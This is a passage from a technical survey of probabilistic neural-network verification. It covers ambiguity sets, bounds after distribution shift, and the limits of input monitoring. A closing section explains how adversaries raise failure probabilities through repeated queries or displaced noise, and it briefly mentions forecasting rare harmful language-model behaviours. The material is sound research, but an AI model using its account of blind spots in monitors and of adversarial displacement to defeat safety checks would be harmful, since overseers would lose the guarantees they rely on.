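With p-boxes for the marginals, the user still has to describe how the features depend on one another. Goubault and colleagues have a version that accepts any known copula and tracks dependence inside the network. With uniform inputs cut into 100 intervals, it puts the probability that y2 ≥ 2 between 0.23 and 0.27, while the version with separate neurons gives 0.05 to 0.52. But with normal inputs cut into only ten intervals, its upper bound is looser, at 0.98 compared with 0.27 for the version with separate neurons. A likely cause is the relu, which sets all negative values to zero. The method has to merge every interval that reaches zero or below, and with few intervals the merged one is very wide.

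Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave both the marginals and the dependence uncertain. They describe each marginal by an *interval belief structure*, a list of intervals whose weights are known only within limits. They describe the dependence by an *imprecise copula*, a pair of functions, and the true copula may be any copula between them.

The central step is to bound the probability of each cell, meaning each combination of one interval per feature. Suppose that a cell covers percentiles a to b of one feature and c to d of another. For a known copula C, its probability is

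C(b, d) − C(a, d) − C(b, c) + C(a, c).

For an imprecise copula, the upper bound uses the upper function in the two added terms and the lower function in the two subtracted terms. The lower bound does the reverse. If the percentiles are also uncertain, the upper bound uses the largest rectangle they permit and the lower bound uses the smallest.

In the instrument example, an input is unsafe if the signal is in its top p, where p is between 1.39% and 3.59%, and x1 is in its top quarter. Three of the four terms are then known exactly, and the formula becomes

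P(X ∈ U) = p − 0.75 + C(1 − p, 0.75).

The result depends on what the user can say about the copula:

| Dependence between the signal and x1 | Limits on C(u, v) | P(X ∈ U) |
|---|---|---|
| None | exactly u·v | 0.35% to 0.90% |
| Not negative | u·v to min(u, v) | 0.35% to 3.6% |
| Not positive | max(u + v − 1, 0) to u·v | 0 to 0.90% |
| Unknown | max(u + v − 1, 0) to min(u, v) | 0 to 3.6% |

If an engineer can argue that high signals do not tend to accompany high values of x1, the upper bound is the same as under independence. That assumption is much easier to defend than independence, and only an imprecise copula can express it.

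The formula is much looser for cells in the middle of the range, because it uses the worst-case value at each of the four corners separately. If the copula is completely unknown, the upper bound for the cell from the 50th to the 60th percentile of both features is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9. The cell's probability can't exceed 0.1, because each feature falls in its own interval with probability 0.1.

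Finer cells do not solve the problem. Suppose the copula is within 0.01 of independence everywhere. Each corner then contributes up to 0.01 of error, so a cell that spans one percentile of each feature gets an upper bound of 0.0401, although its probability under independence is only 0.0001. The method adds up the bounds of all the cells in a region, so the errors accumulate. An obvious improvement would be to cap each cell's bound at the weight of its marginal intervals.

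The amount of computation is a more immediate obstacle. If a layer has 50 neurons, as in ACAS Xu, and each neuron's range has only ten intervals, there are 10^50 cells. The number of intervals per neuron also multiplies at every weighted sum. The paper does not implement the method, and predicts that making it practical will require careful merging of intervals. For now, the method proves that sound bounds of this kind exist, and the problem in the table above is about as large as anyone can solve with it by hand.

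### Sets defined by a mean and a covariance

Another common ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Defining it requires no copula or marginals, and it includes heavy-tailed distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses this set to bound how bad the worst outcomes are on average, as well as how often they occur.

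Let L be a loss that is positive when the network violates the property. The *conditional value-at-risk* at level ε is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. For ε = 0.05, it is the average over the worst 5%. Formally,

CVaR(L) = the minimum over β of β + E[max(L − β, 0)] / ε.

The *worst-case conditional value-at-risk* is the largest conditional value-at-risk for any distribution in the ambiguity set. If it is at most zero, the upper probability of a violation is at most ε. If that probability were greater than ε, some distribution in the set would make more than a fraction ε of the losses positive, so the average of its worst fraction ε would also be positive.

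No one can check infinitely many distributions one by one, but for a quadratic loss a semidefinite program gives the exact answer. Write the loss as

L(x) = xᵀΠx + 2θᵀx + ρ.

The program minimises β + Tr(ΩN)/ε over the number β and the symmetric matrix N, subject to

N ⪰ 0 and N − [Π, θ; θᵀ, ρ − β] ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the semicolon separates the rows of a block matrix, and Ω contains the expected values of all products of the features and the constant 1. The matrix N defines a quadratic function of x. The two conditions make this function at least zero and at least L(x) − β everywhere, so it is never below max(L(x) − β, 0). Its expected value is Tr(ΩN), which is the same for every distribution in the set because it depends only on the mean and covariance. A single calculation therefore covers them all.

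A network's loss is not quadratic, so Kishida borrows the constraints that Fazlyab and colleagues use to describe activation functions. The condition has the form

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where the three matrices describe the input, the activations and the safety requirement. If it holds, the loss at the output is at most a quadratic function of the input, for every input. A bound on the worst-case risk of that quadratic function then also applies to the network. When the input region is an ellipsoid of fixed shape, the result is the same as that of the Chebyshev ellipsoids described earlier, but the new method also handles regions with flat sides.

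Because the ambiguity set is so large, guarding against rare events requires a very large safety margin. For a flat boundary, the worst-case risk is at most zero if the mean is at least √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations inside the safe side. The upper probability equals ε at exactly the same distance, so limiting the severity as well requires no extra margin.

| Permitted failure probability | Distance needed, normal distribution | Distance needed, any distribution with the same mean and variance |
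|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 2 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 1,000 |

In the two-input example, Marshall and Olkin's inequality for convex regions gives the unsafe region an upper probability of 1/(1 + 4.75) = 17%, where 4.75 is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe point. This is well below the 42% from an ellipsoid, but still 30 times the 0.57% for a normal signal and a clipping instrument. The bound is the best possible for this ambiguity set, although the distribution that attains it has 17% of inputs at exactly (1, 1), which no real instrument would produce.

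Kishida tested a small classifier on 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. The test inputs came from six families of distributions, all with the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6. The margin is the score for 6 minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means an error.

| Distribution | Correct | Mean margin | Mean margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 8.1 | 6.5 |
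| Normal | 100% | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Power law | 97.3% | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Lognormal | 98.6% | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Weibull | 98.5% | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Student-t | 94.3% | 5.8 | −0.1 |

A user who knows only the mean and covariance cannot tell these rows apart, although the error rate ranges from zero to 5.7%. The average over the worst 20% also reveals differences that the error rate hides: uniform and normal inputs both produce no errors, but the normal inputs come closer to producing some. The experiment does not test the certificate itself, because the paper does not report whether the digit images satisfied its condition. (The paper also prints the classification requirement with the wrong sign, so that read literally it demands misclassification.)

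### A family of distributions around explored inputs

Semidefinite programs are too slow for large systems, and sometimes the user has only a simulator. In *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024) verify simulated robots with trained controllers. They look for a performance level that the robot reaches with at least 95% probability under every distribution of starting states in a family.

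The family contains every mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is a fixed mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions and Q can be any distribution. The upper probability of any possible event A is therefore (1 − α)P(A) + α. If even one starting state is certain to lead to failure, some distribution in the family assigns failure a probability of at least α, so a 95% guarantee for the whole family is impossible if α exceeds 5%.

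To find the performance level, the method trains three small networks to predict the robot's performance from its starting state. The highest and lowest of the three predictions form an interval. A verification tool called Sherlock then finds the starting state where this interval is widest. The method simulates 200 starts near that state, retrains the networks and repeats this 20 times. The whole procedure uses 4,200 simulations. The reported performance level is the lowest prediction Sherlock finds over the explored regions, minus a safety allowance.

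The theorem behind the allowance states that the true performance lies within λβ of the interval with a probability of at least 1 − 1/λ, where β is a penalty on wide intervals in the training loss and λ = 20 gives 95%. The theorem has no condition on how well the networks are trained, but it needs one, since three networks that always output the same wrong number would violate it. For a single distribution, the missing condition is that training reaches the minimum of the loss. At that minimum, raising the top of the interval slightly leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so the average overshoot above the interval is β/2. By Markov's inequality, the overshoot exceeds λβ with a probability of at most 1/(2λ), and the same holds below the interval. For a family of distributions, training must reach the minimum under the least favourable one, which training on 4,200 simulations can only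 approximate.

The experiments covered ten simulated robots with between 4 and 47 input dimensions. For each robot, at least 99.1% of 20,000 uniformly drawn starts reached the reported level, above the 95% target. The experiments also compared the method's prediction intervals with conformal prediction, which uses errors on past cases to build an interval for the next case from the same distribution. On test starts from a different distribution, conformal prediction fell below 95% coverage for six of the ten robots, while the paper's method covered at least 99% for all ten.

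This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the change of distribution did not reduce conformal prediction's average coverage, which was 94.7% before and 94.8% after. Dutta and colleagues achieve higher coverage mainly by using wider intervals. Their intervals are up to 35 times as wide as those from conformal prediction for the simplest robot, though slightly narrower for one other. The new test distribution was uniform over the whole range of starting states, and Dutta and colleagues count it as a member of the family. In many dimensions, it belongs to the family only if the small explored regions have almost no weight in P or α is close to 1.

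### Wide bounds and false precision

Critics can object that a large ambiguity set makes the bound uninformative, and that the user still has to justify the set. Against this stands the warning from Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues that a single precise model can create false confidence. The running example gives both sides some support:

| What the user assumes | P(X ∈ U) |
|---|---|
| Normal signal with mean 0, independent of x1 | 0.57% |
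| Normal signal with mean within 0.1 of zero, independent of x1 | 0.35% to 0.90% |
| The same signal, unknown dependence | 0 to 3.6% |
| Only the means and covariance of the signal and x1 | 0 to 17% |

The objection is strongest in the last row, where a distribution that nobody believes in determines the bound. The 17% is cautious, but that does not make it useful. The set uses only a mean and a covariance and leaves out other things the user almost certainly knows, for instance that readings are spread out rather than concentrated on one value.

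Parameter ranges can also be too wide. Goubault and colleagues consider a version of the example where x2 is normal with standard deviation 0.33 and a mean anywhere between 0 and 1, and x1 is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66. If the instrument clips, the violation probability can be anywhere from 0.003% to 3.2%. A user learns little about the system from this interval, except that the assumptions are too weak to narrow down the probability. Assuming a single mean of 0.5 would have given a precise answer within this interval, with no sign that it could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

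Data alone can sometimes justify a set of distributions, although it cannot justify a single distribution. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality from the previous section, for example, gives a p-box. With 10,000 recordings and 95% confidence, the true cumulative distribution function lies within 0.014 of the observed one. If 2.28% of the recorded signals are above the instrument's limit, the upper probability of such a signal is 3.6%. Multiplying by the factor of one quarter for x1 gives a bound of 0.91% on the violation probability, with no assumption about the shape of the signal's distribution. This bound is less than twice the figure for an exactly known normal signal, and it satisfies a 1% requirement.

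The same p-box is useless for a requirement of one in a million, because it allows any tail event to have a probability of 1.4%. A smaller set would need support from physics, as a single distribution would. An ambiguity set therefore does not reduce the evidence needed to establish a very low failure rate, but its upper bound shows when that evidence is missing.

The width can also help a user decide what to measure next. Suppose the failure probability must be at most 0.7%. The single normal distribution meets this requirement at 0.57%, but the set with an uncertain mean does not, because its upper bound is 0.90%. Calibrating the instrument to within 0.03 instead of 0.1 would lower that bound to 0.65%, which is enough if the signal and x1 are independent. If their dependence is unknown, calibration barely lowers the bound, which would be 2.3% even with a perfectly calibrated instrument,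 so the user should first record the two inputs together.

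## What a bound still says after a distribution shift

Even if an engineer chose the input distribution well, the inputs may change after verification, for example because a sensor ages or a bank starts lending in another region. Let D(U) be the probability of the unsafe region U under the assumed input distribution D, and let p be a sound upper bound on D(U). After the *distribution shift*, inputs follow another distribution Q. The old bound limits Q(U) only if the user knows something about how far Q is from D, and the limit depends heavily on how that distance is measured.

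### Converting a distance into a bound

Let d and q be the densities of D and Q.

- If q is nowhere more than M times d, integrating over U gives Q(U) ≤ Mp.
- The *total variation distance* t is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and D give to the same event. U is one such event, so Q(U) ≤ p + t.
- The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average of (q/d − 1)² under D. The difference Q(U) − D(U) is the integral of q/d − 1 over U, weighted by D, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits it to √(χ²p).
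- The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* K is the average of ln(q/d) under Q, measured in nats. Grouping outcomes can never increase it, a fact called the data-processing inequality. With only two outcomes, safe and unsafe, u = Q(U) must therefore satisfy u·ln(u/p) + (1 − u)·ln((1 − u)/(1 − p)) ≤ K whenever u exceeds p. A computer can easily find the largest such u.

The *Wasserstein distance* W measures how far inputs have to move. Pair each input from D with one from Q so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. This average is W. If the input from Q is unsafe, then either its partner lies within r of U or the two are more than r apart. By Markov's inequality, partners are more than r apart with probability at most W/r, so for every r > 0

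Q(U) ≤ D(within r of U) + W/r.

After a distribution shift, p alone does not bound the probability of an unsafe input. If all the inputs from D lie one millimetre outside the unsafe set U, a shift of one millimetre can move them all into it.

| Measure of shift | Size of the shift | Bound on Q(U) for p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | at most 2 | 2 in a million |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1 | 0.1% |
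| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.1 nat | 1.2% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 1 nat | 9.5% |
| Wasserstein distance | any | none, unless the probability near U is also known |

Except for the one in the last row, these limits are essentially the best possible. For each, some Q reaches the limit by raising the density by a constant factor throughout U and lowering it slightly everywhere else.

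### Why small probabilities are the most fragile

Redirecting 1% of all inputs into U multiplies a violation probability of one in a million by 10,000. The density ratio in U (10,000) and the chi-squared divergence (100) are both large after this shift. But the total variation distance is only 0.01 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence only 0.08 nat, because both mostly reflect what happens to the other 99% of inputs.

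A lower p is not always worth the extra computation. Suppose a verifier lowers its bound p from one in a million to one in a trillion. With a limited density ratio, the bound on Q(U) also falls by a factor of a million. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, it falls by a factor of a thousand. With a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.1 nat, it falls only from 1.2% to 0.47%, and with a total variation distance of 0.01, it stays at 1%.

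Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, point out that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is of little use for rare events, where relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones. They replace it with the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α. For α > 1, their inequality is equivalent to

Q(U) ≤ p^((α−1)/α) · (E[(q/d)^α])^(1/α),

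where E is the average under D. At α = 2 the bound contains the square root of p, as with the chi-squared divergence. As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the second factor approaches the largest density ratio. A high order thus keeps the bound close to the scale of p, provided that the high moments of the density ratio are not too large.

Limiting the density ratio itself is often unrealistic. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, object that this limit forces the tails of Q to fall at least as fast as those of D. In one of their examples, the model is based on 124 lithium-ion battery failure times, very few of them in the tails, so nobody could rule out that the true tails fall more slowly than the model's.

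The next table applies each measure to two ordinary shifts. D is normal, and U lies beyond a flat boundary 4.75 standard deviations from the mean, so p is one in a million. The mean moves 0.2 standard deviations towards the boundary in the middle column, and the standard deviation grows by 20% in the last column. Every row uses the exact distance between D and Q.

| What the user knows about the shift | Mean drifts | Spread grows |
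|---|---|---|
| Q itself (the true violation probability) | 2.6 in a million | 37 in a million |
| Rényi divergence of the best order | 2.8 in a million | 112 in a million |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.29% | 0.50% |
| Total variation distance | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Wasserstein distance, with the best r | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Largest density ratio | no bound | no bound |

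Describing the drift by its total variation distance gives a bound 30,000 times the true value. The Rényi bound is within 10% of the true value, but it requires an order of about 26, so the user must know the 26th moment of the density ratio. When the spread grows, the Rényi divergence is infinite for every order above 3.3, so the best Rényi bound is three times the true value.

The Wasserstein distance gives a poor bound because it limits only the average movement, so a few inputs may move a long way. The *∞-Wasserstein distance* limits the largest movement between partners. If it is w, then Q(U) ≤ D(within w of U), with no added term. For the drifting mean, this gives the exact answer, 2.6 in a million. For the growing spread, it gives no useful bound, because readings far out in the tail move without limit. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of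 neural networks*, describe the same difference for image classifiers. Limiting the largest movement means perturbing every image by at most a fixed amount, while limiting the average allows strictly more damage. Their accuracy bounds are first-order approximations for small shifts, so they are not sound for a shift of a given size.

### Inputs that D rules out

If D gives probability zero to some set A of inputs, two networks that differ only on A have the same violation probability p under D, even if one is safe on A and the other is unsafe there. Any bound on Q(U) that uses only p and a distance must hold for both networks, so it has to count every input in A as a failure. The density ratio, the chi-squared divergence and the Kullback-Leibler divergence all become infinite if Q puts any probability on A. The total variation distance stays finite, but it is at least Q(A).

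Suppose that, in the two-input network from the earlier sections, the instrument behind x2 truncates its readings at ±1, so the violation probability is zero. A technician then replaces it with an instrument that clips, and 4.6% of readings now sit exactly at −1 or 1, values to which D gave no probability. The total variation distance between D and the new distribution is 0.046, so the bound on the violation probability rises from zero to 4.6%, while the true probability is 0.57%.

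The ∞-Wasserstein distance gives a much better result. With the best pairing, no reading moves by more than 0.15, and D assigns probability 0.61% to inputs that a change of up to 0.15 in x2 could make unsafe. To compute this figure, the user has to know where U lies just beyond the inputs that D allows. That information comes from analysing the network there, not from p alone.

### Guarantees carried across a shift

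Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use a simulator that may behave differently from the real system to find a region that contains the system's whole path over a fixed time with a chosen probability. They train a neural network to predict paths, use a verification tool to enclose its outputs, and widen the enclosure by a quantile of the prediction errors on fresh simulated paths. To allow for a total variation shift of 0.15, they use roughly the 95% quantile instead of the 80% quantile that would be enough without a shift.

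The experiments used a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and a neural network controller, and an unstable oscillator. The "real" systems were the same simulations with more noise.

| System | Shift allowed for | Target | Errors within the corrected limit | Errors within the uncorrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, noise variance × 1.8 | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, noise variance × 2.2 | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
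| Oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The correction was clearly necessary for the prediction errors. The quadcopter's final regions contained all 10,000 test paths with or without the correction, evidently because the enclosures were already loose. The oscillator's region contained 95.9% of paths with the correction and 56.5% without it.

Hashemi and colleagues fix the size of the shift in advance and check it against 300,000 simulated paths. They make the check much easier by comparing only the distributions of the prediction error, which is a single number per path. A user without a simulator of the real system would need recordings of that system instead. The correction for total variation is added to the failure probability, so allowing for a shift of 0.15 means accepting a failure probability of at least 15%, and the method cannot preserve a bound of one in a million.

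Guarantees of this kind also exist for networks far too large to verify. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound a classifier's error rate after a shift without looking inside the network. They use the *Hellinger distance* ρ, defined by ρ² = 1 − ∫√(qd), where q and d now describe images together with their labels. If the original error rate is ε, the new one is at most

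ε + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)·ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε).

The certificates hold with 99% confidence and cover EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The formula has the same weakness for rare events as total variation, because the bound does not fall below ρ²(2 − ρ²), or about 2% for ρ = 0.1, however small ε is.

One of their tests shows that this caution is not always excessive. They coloured handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 red, and the classifier learned to rely on colour. They then swapped the colours in a fraction f of the images. A classifier that is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones has an error rate of f. Here ρ² = 1 − √(1 − f), and with ε = 0 the formula gives exactly f, so the certificate is as tight as it can be.

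In another test, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for small photographs and for restaurant and business reviews. The bounds held, with a clear gap between them and the observed error rates. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the certificate also covers many shifts that change more than class frequencies. The size of the shift is an assumption throughout. A user can calculate it from the old and new class frequencies if nothing else changes. If the inputs change, estimating the distance from data is largely an open problem, according to Weber and colleagues.

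In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) learn regions that should contain a system's future paths even if someone perturbs each path by up to R. If the paths then follow a distribution at Wasserstein distance W from the original, the upper bound on the failure probability rises by W/R, the same term as in the inequality above. They trained on 1,000 simulated paths, tested on 3,000 from slightly shifted normal distributions, and found failure rates below the bound in every case. They knew both distributions and used 0.0243 as an upper limit on W. If R was 0.03, as in their other experiment, the bound was at least 0.81, so the test could hardly have failed.

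Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, avoid the added term by using the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Their method decides how long a vehicle can keep following a high-performance controller before it must switch to a backup. It simulates many futures under the assumed noise and counts a future as a failure if its safety margin falls below Lβ, where β is the largest possible movement of the noise and L limits how fast the margin can change with the noise. If the true distribution is within β of the assumed one, the true failure rate is no higher than the bound obtained from this inflated count. They applied the method to simulated vehicles, including a racing car and a fighter jet. The guarantee assumes that β is known. If it isn't, they suggest tuning it, which can produce sensible driving but no longer gives a guarantee about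 the real noise.

A single rare fault can make the largest movement enormous. Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, studied a measure that handles this, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies it to planning safe motion in changing surroundings. Most inputs may move by at most ε, while a fraction ρ may move anywhere. For the unsafe region this gives

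Q(U) ≤ D(within ε of U) + ρ.

If a loose connection affects one in 10,000 readings, the bound cannot go below 100 in a million, but a few extreme readings no longer make it useless. The user still has to supply both ε and ρ.

### Reweighting a verified partition

The user needs these inequalities only because they have reduced the verification to a single number. The verifiers of Boetius and colleagues and Li and colleagues reach a verdict on each box that does not depend on D, so the verdicts still hold under Q. If V is again the set of inputs not proved safe, then Q(U) ≤ Q(V) for every Q. To compute Q(V), the user only has to add up the probabilities of the boxes under Q, without analyzing the network again.

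In the two-input example with the clipping instrument, V was the set where x1 is between 1 and 2 and x2 is above 0.9. The table reweights it for several changes:

| Distribution in use | Q(V), the new bound | True Q(U) |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.90% | 0.57% |
| Signal mean drifts from 0 to 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.90% |
| Signal standard deviation grows from 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| x1 is at least 1 half of the time, not a quarter | 1.8% | 1.1% |
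| Signals above 0.9 occur only when x1 is at least 1 | 3.6% | 2.3% |

A user who had kept only the 0.90% figure would get a bound of 3.4% in the second row, instead of 1.4%, from the drifting signal's Kullback-Leibler divergence (0.02 nat). Li and colleagues' algorithm keeps the lists of safe, unsafe and undecided boxes in memory until it finishes, but returns only the two ends of the probability interval. Saving the lists as well would make the result reusable. A linear bound L(x) can be just as reusable, since the user can recompute the probability that L(X) is positive for any distribution on the same input set.

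Reweighting stays sound for every Q, but the resulting bound can become loose. Li and colleagues always split the undecided box with the highest probability under D, so the boxes they leave undecided may be large where D assigns little probability. If Q assigns high probability there, the verifier can resume and split those boxes, and all earlier verdicts remain valid.

Inputs outside the analysed region are a bigger concern. Li and colleagues suggest starting from a region that contains, for example, more than 99.999% of the assumed normal distribution. With five independent features, a box that contains 99.999% extends 4.75 standard deviations from the mean in each direction. If every standard deviation is actually 50% larger than assumed, the probability outside the box rises from 0.001% to 0.76%, and all of it counts as unsafe.

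A shift can also make the probabilities harder to compute. Li and colleagues' change of coordinates removes only the correlations in D. If the correlations change, multiplying interval probabilities no longer gives the correct probability for the same boxes, and the user needs numerical integration or sampling.

### What monitoring can detect

The user needs to know something about Q to reweight a partition or to trust any bound on a shift. Monitoring the inputs provides some of this information and works well for broad changes. About 325 readings are enough to detect a drift of 0.2 standard deviations in a normal signal with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 200 are enough to detect a 20% increase in the standard deviation.

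Rare changes are much harder to detect. Suppose that Q differs from D only in that one of every 10,000 inputs is now unsafe. The violation probability rises from one in a million to about 100 in a million, but the total variation distance is only 0.0001. We can pair inputs from D and Q so that all N pairs match with probability (1 − 0.0001)^N, and no monitor can tell identical inputs apart. After 1,000 inputs, the chance of a justified alarm can therefore exceed the chance of a false one by at most 9.5 percentage points, even for a monitor designed for exactly this change. Reaching 95% detection with 5% false alarms takes at least 23,000 inputs, of which two or three are probably unsafe.

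A monitor that isn't designed to detect a specific shift needs far more data. It can't simply measure the distance between D and a sample of recorded inputs because, as Weber and colleagues note, the Hellinger distance between any finite sample and any continuous distribution is 1, its largest possible value. Practical monitors therefore compare summaries, such as the mean and spread of each feature. By the data-processing inequality, the inputs have shifted at least as much as any summary of them, but they can also shift while a summary stays the same. In the last row of the reweighting table, each feature keeps its distribution but the dependence between the two changes. A monitor that checks one feature at a time would miss this shift, although the violation probability quadruples.

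A monitor can also raise an alarm about a shift that doesn't make violations more likely. If x1 stays between −2 and 0 in use, the total variation distance from the assumed distribution is 0.5, which any reasonable monitor would detect quickly. But V, the set of violating inputs, contains no inputs in that range, so the violation probability drops to zero.

The most useful thing to monitor is therefore how often inputs fall in V. The check takes little compute, requires no knowledge of the correct outputs, and ignores shifts among inputs that the verifier has proved safe. Confirming a very low rate still takes many inputs, because observing N inputs with none in V supports only an upper bound of about 3/N. The system can also switch to a backup controller whenever an input falls in V. The network then controls the system only on inputs proved safe, and a shift changes only how often the backup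 takes over, but the backup has to be safe for the inputs it handles.

No check on the inputs alone can detect a change in what they mean. If a distance sensor starts to read 200 metres too high, the network may receive ordinary inputs from a box that the verifier proved safe, and give advice that is correct for the reported distance but dangerous for the real one. To detect this, the user needs an independent measurement of the distance.

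## Inputs chosen by an adversary

Unlike an ageing sensor, an adversary changes a network's inputs specifically to make the network fail. The guarantee that a violation probability p still provides depends on how much the adversary controls. Some adversaries can only draw more inputs from the assumed input distribution D, some can shift the centre of the noise, and some can submit any input they like.

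### Repeated draws

Suppose that the adversary can make the system process N independent inputs from D and needs only one failure. All N inputs are safe with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the probability of at least one failure is 1% after 10,000 independent draws, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. The bound on p is still correct, but the user has to allow for the number of draws, N. The probability of at least one failure is never more than Np, even if the draws depend on one another. To keep it below 1% over a million draws, p has to be about one in 100 million or less.

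Even without an adversary, rare failures are likely to occur if a system has enough users. At a failure rate of one in a million, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of finding nothing, while a billion requests produce about 1,000 failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour. They use the largest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries.

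The largest failure probabilities matter even more if someone can choose which query to repeat. Suppose a network fails on one image in 10,000 under 1% of noise draws and never fails on the others. The average failure probability is one in a million, but someone who has found a vulnerable image needs about 100 attempts on average to cause a failure.

An adversary with a copy of the network can also draw inputs and test them in private. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) cites an average of 70.9 milliseconds to run a large image classifier once. At that speed, a million runs take about 20 hours on one graphics processor. If the system accepts image files rather than readings from its own sensor, the adversary can then submit only the input that failed.

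### Displacing the noise

Suppose the input is a fixed image x0 plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. The adversary knows the network and adds a vector v of length s, but must choose v before the noise is drawn. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and let t be the distance of an input from x0 measured along v.

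1. At any input, the displaced density divided by the original density is exp(st/σ² − s²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on t and grows with it.
2. Let H be the half-space of all inputs with t ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(p). Under the original noise, t is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so H has probability p.
3. Compare H with any unsafe region U that also has probability p. The part of U outside H and the part of H outside U have the same original probability, but the density ratio is higher in H. After the displacement, U therefore has at most the probability of H. This exchange argument is the Neyman-Pearson lemma.
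4. The displacement raises the mean of t to s, so the new probability of H is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s/σ).

The violation probability after the displacement is therefore at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s/σ).

This expression grows with p, so the inequality also holds if p is only an upper bound. It is exact if the unsafe region lies behind a flat boundary and the adversary pushes straight towards it.

| Length of the displacement | p = 1% | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
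|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 9.2% | 0.009% | 0.00003% |
| 3σ | 75% | 4.0% | 0.14% |
| 5σ | 99.6% | 60% | 16% |

Lowering p from one in a million to one in a billion takes a very large number of samples, but the adversary then has to push only 1.24σ further for the same effect.

In many dimensions, 5σ is small compared with the noise itself. For an image with 784 pixels, the noise vector typically has length 28σ, and a 5σ displacement spread evenly changes each pixel by only 0.18σ. Yet that displacement can raise the probability of failure from one in a million to 60%. The noise is mostly harmless because its direction is random, so it moves the input only about σ towards any particular boundary. An adversary can move the input the full 5σ towards the boundary.

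This bound is far better than the general divergence inequalities, which would allow a violation probability of about 5% for a displacement of 1σ, but it relies on the noise being normal. Suppose instead that the noise is uniform and the adversary shifts each of the 784 pixels by 0.1% of the noise's range. The chance that at least one pixel leaves its original range is 1 − 0.999^784 = 54%. D gives those inputs probability zero, so all of them could be unsafe. Even if p is one in a million, the violation probability is therefore only guaranteed to be at most about 54%. With normal noise of the same variance, the same displacement would raise the bound to just 1.6 in a million.

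An adversary who can see the noise before choosing the displacement is more dangerous. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply a classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to this case. If the true violation probability is p, then the fraction of noisy inputs within s of an unsafe point is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s/σ).

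The same formula now gives a lower limit on the adversary's success. If p is one in a million, at least 60% of noisy inputs are within 5σ of an unsafe point, whatever the shape of the unsafe region. Using this inequality requires a lower bound on the violation probability, which verifiers that split the input space into boxes also provide.

### How far random noise is from adversarial noise

Researchers measured this gap on image classifiers well before most of the verifiers in the earlier sections existed. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that when the decision boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest one that causes an error, where d is the number of features. For ImageNet photographs, the factor is nearly 400. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform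 ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the √d rule to both types of noise in the title.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an adversary who can search only a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. This adversary needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the minimum length r. With 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation is only ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see. On four real networks, the average measured length was within 10% of the prediction whenever m was at least 1% of d. In one demonstration, they hid faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph, and the network labelled it a pineapple.

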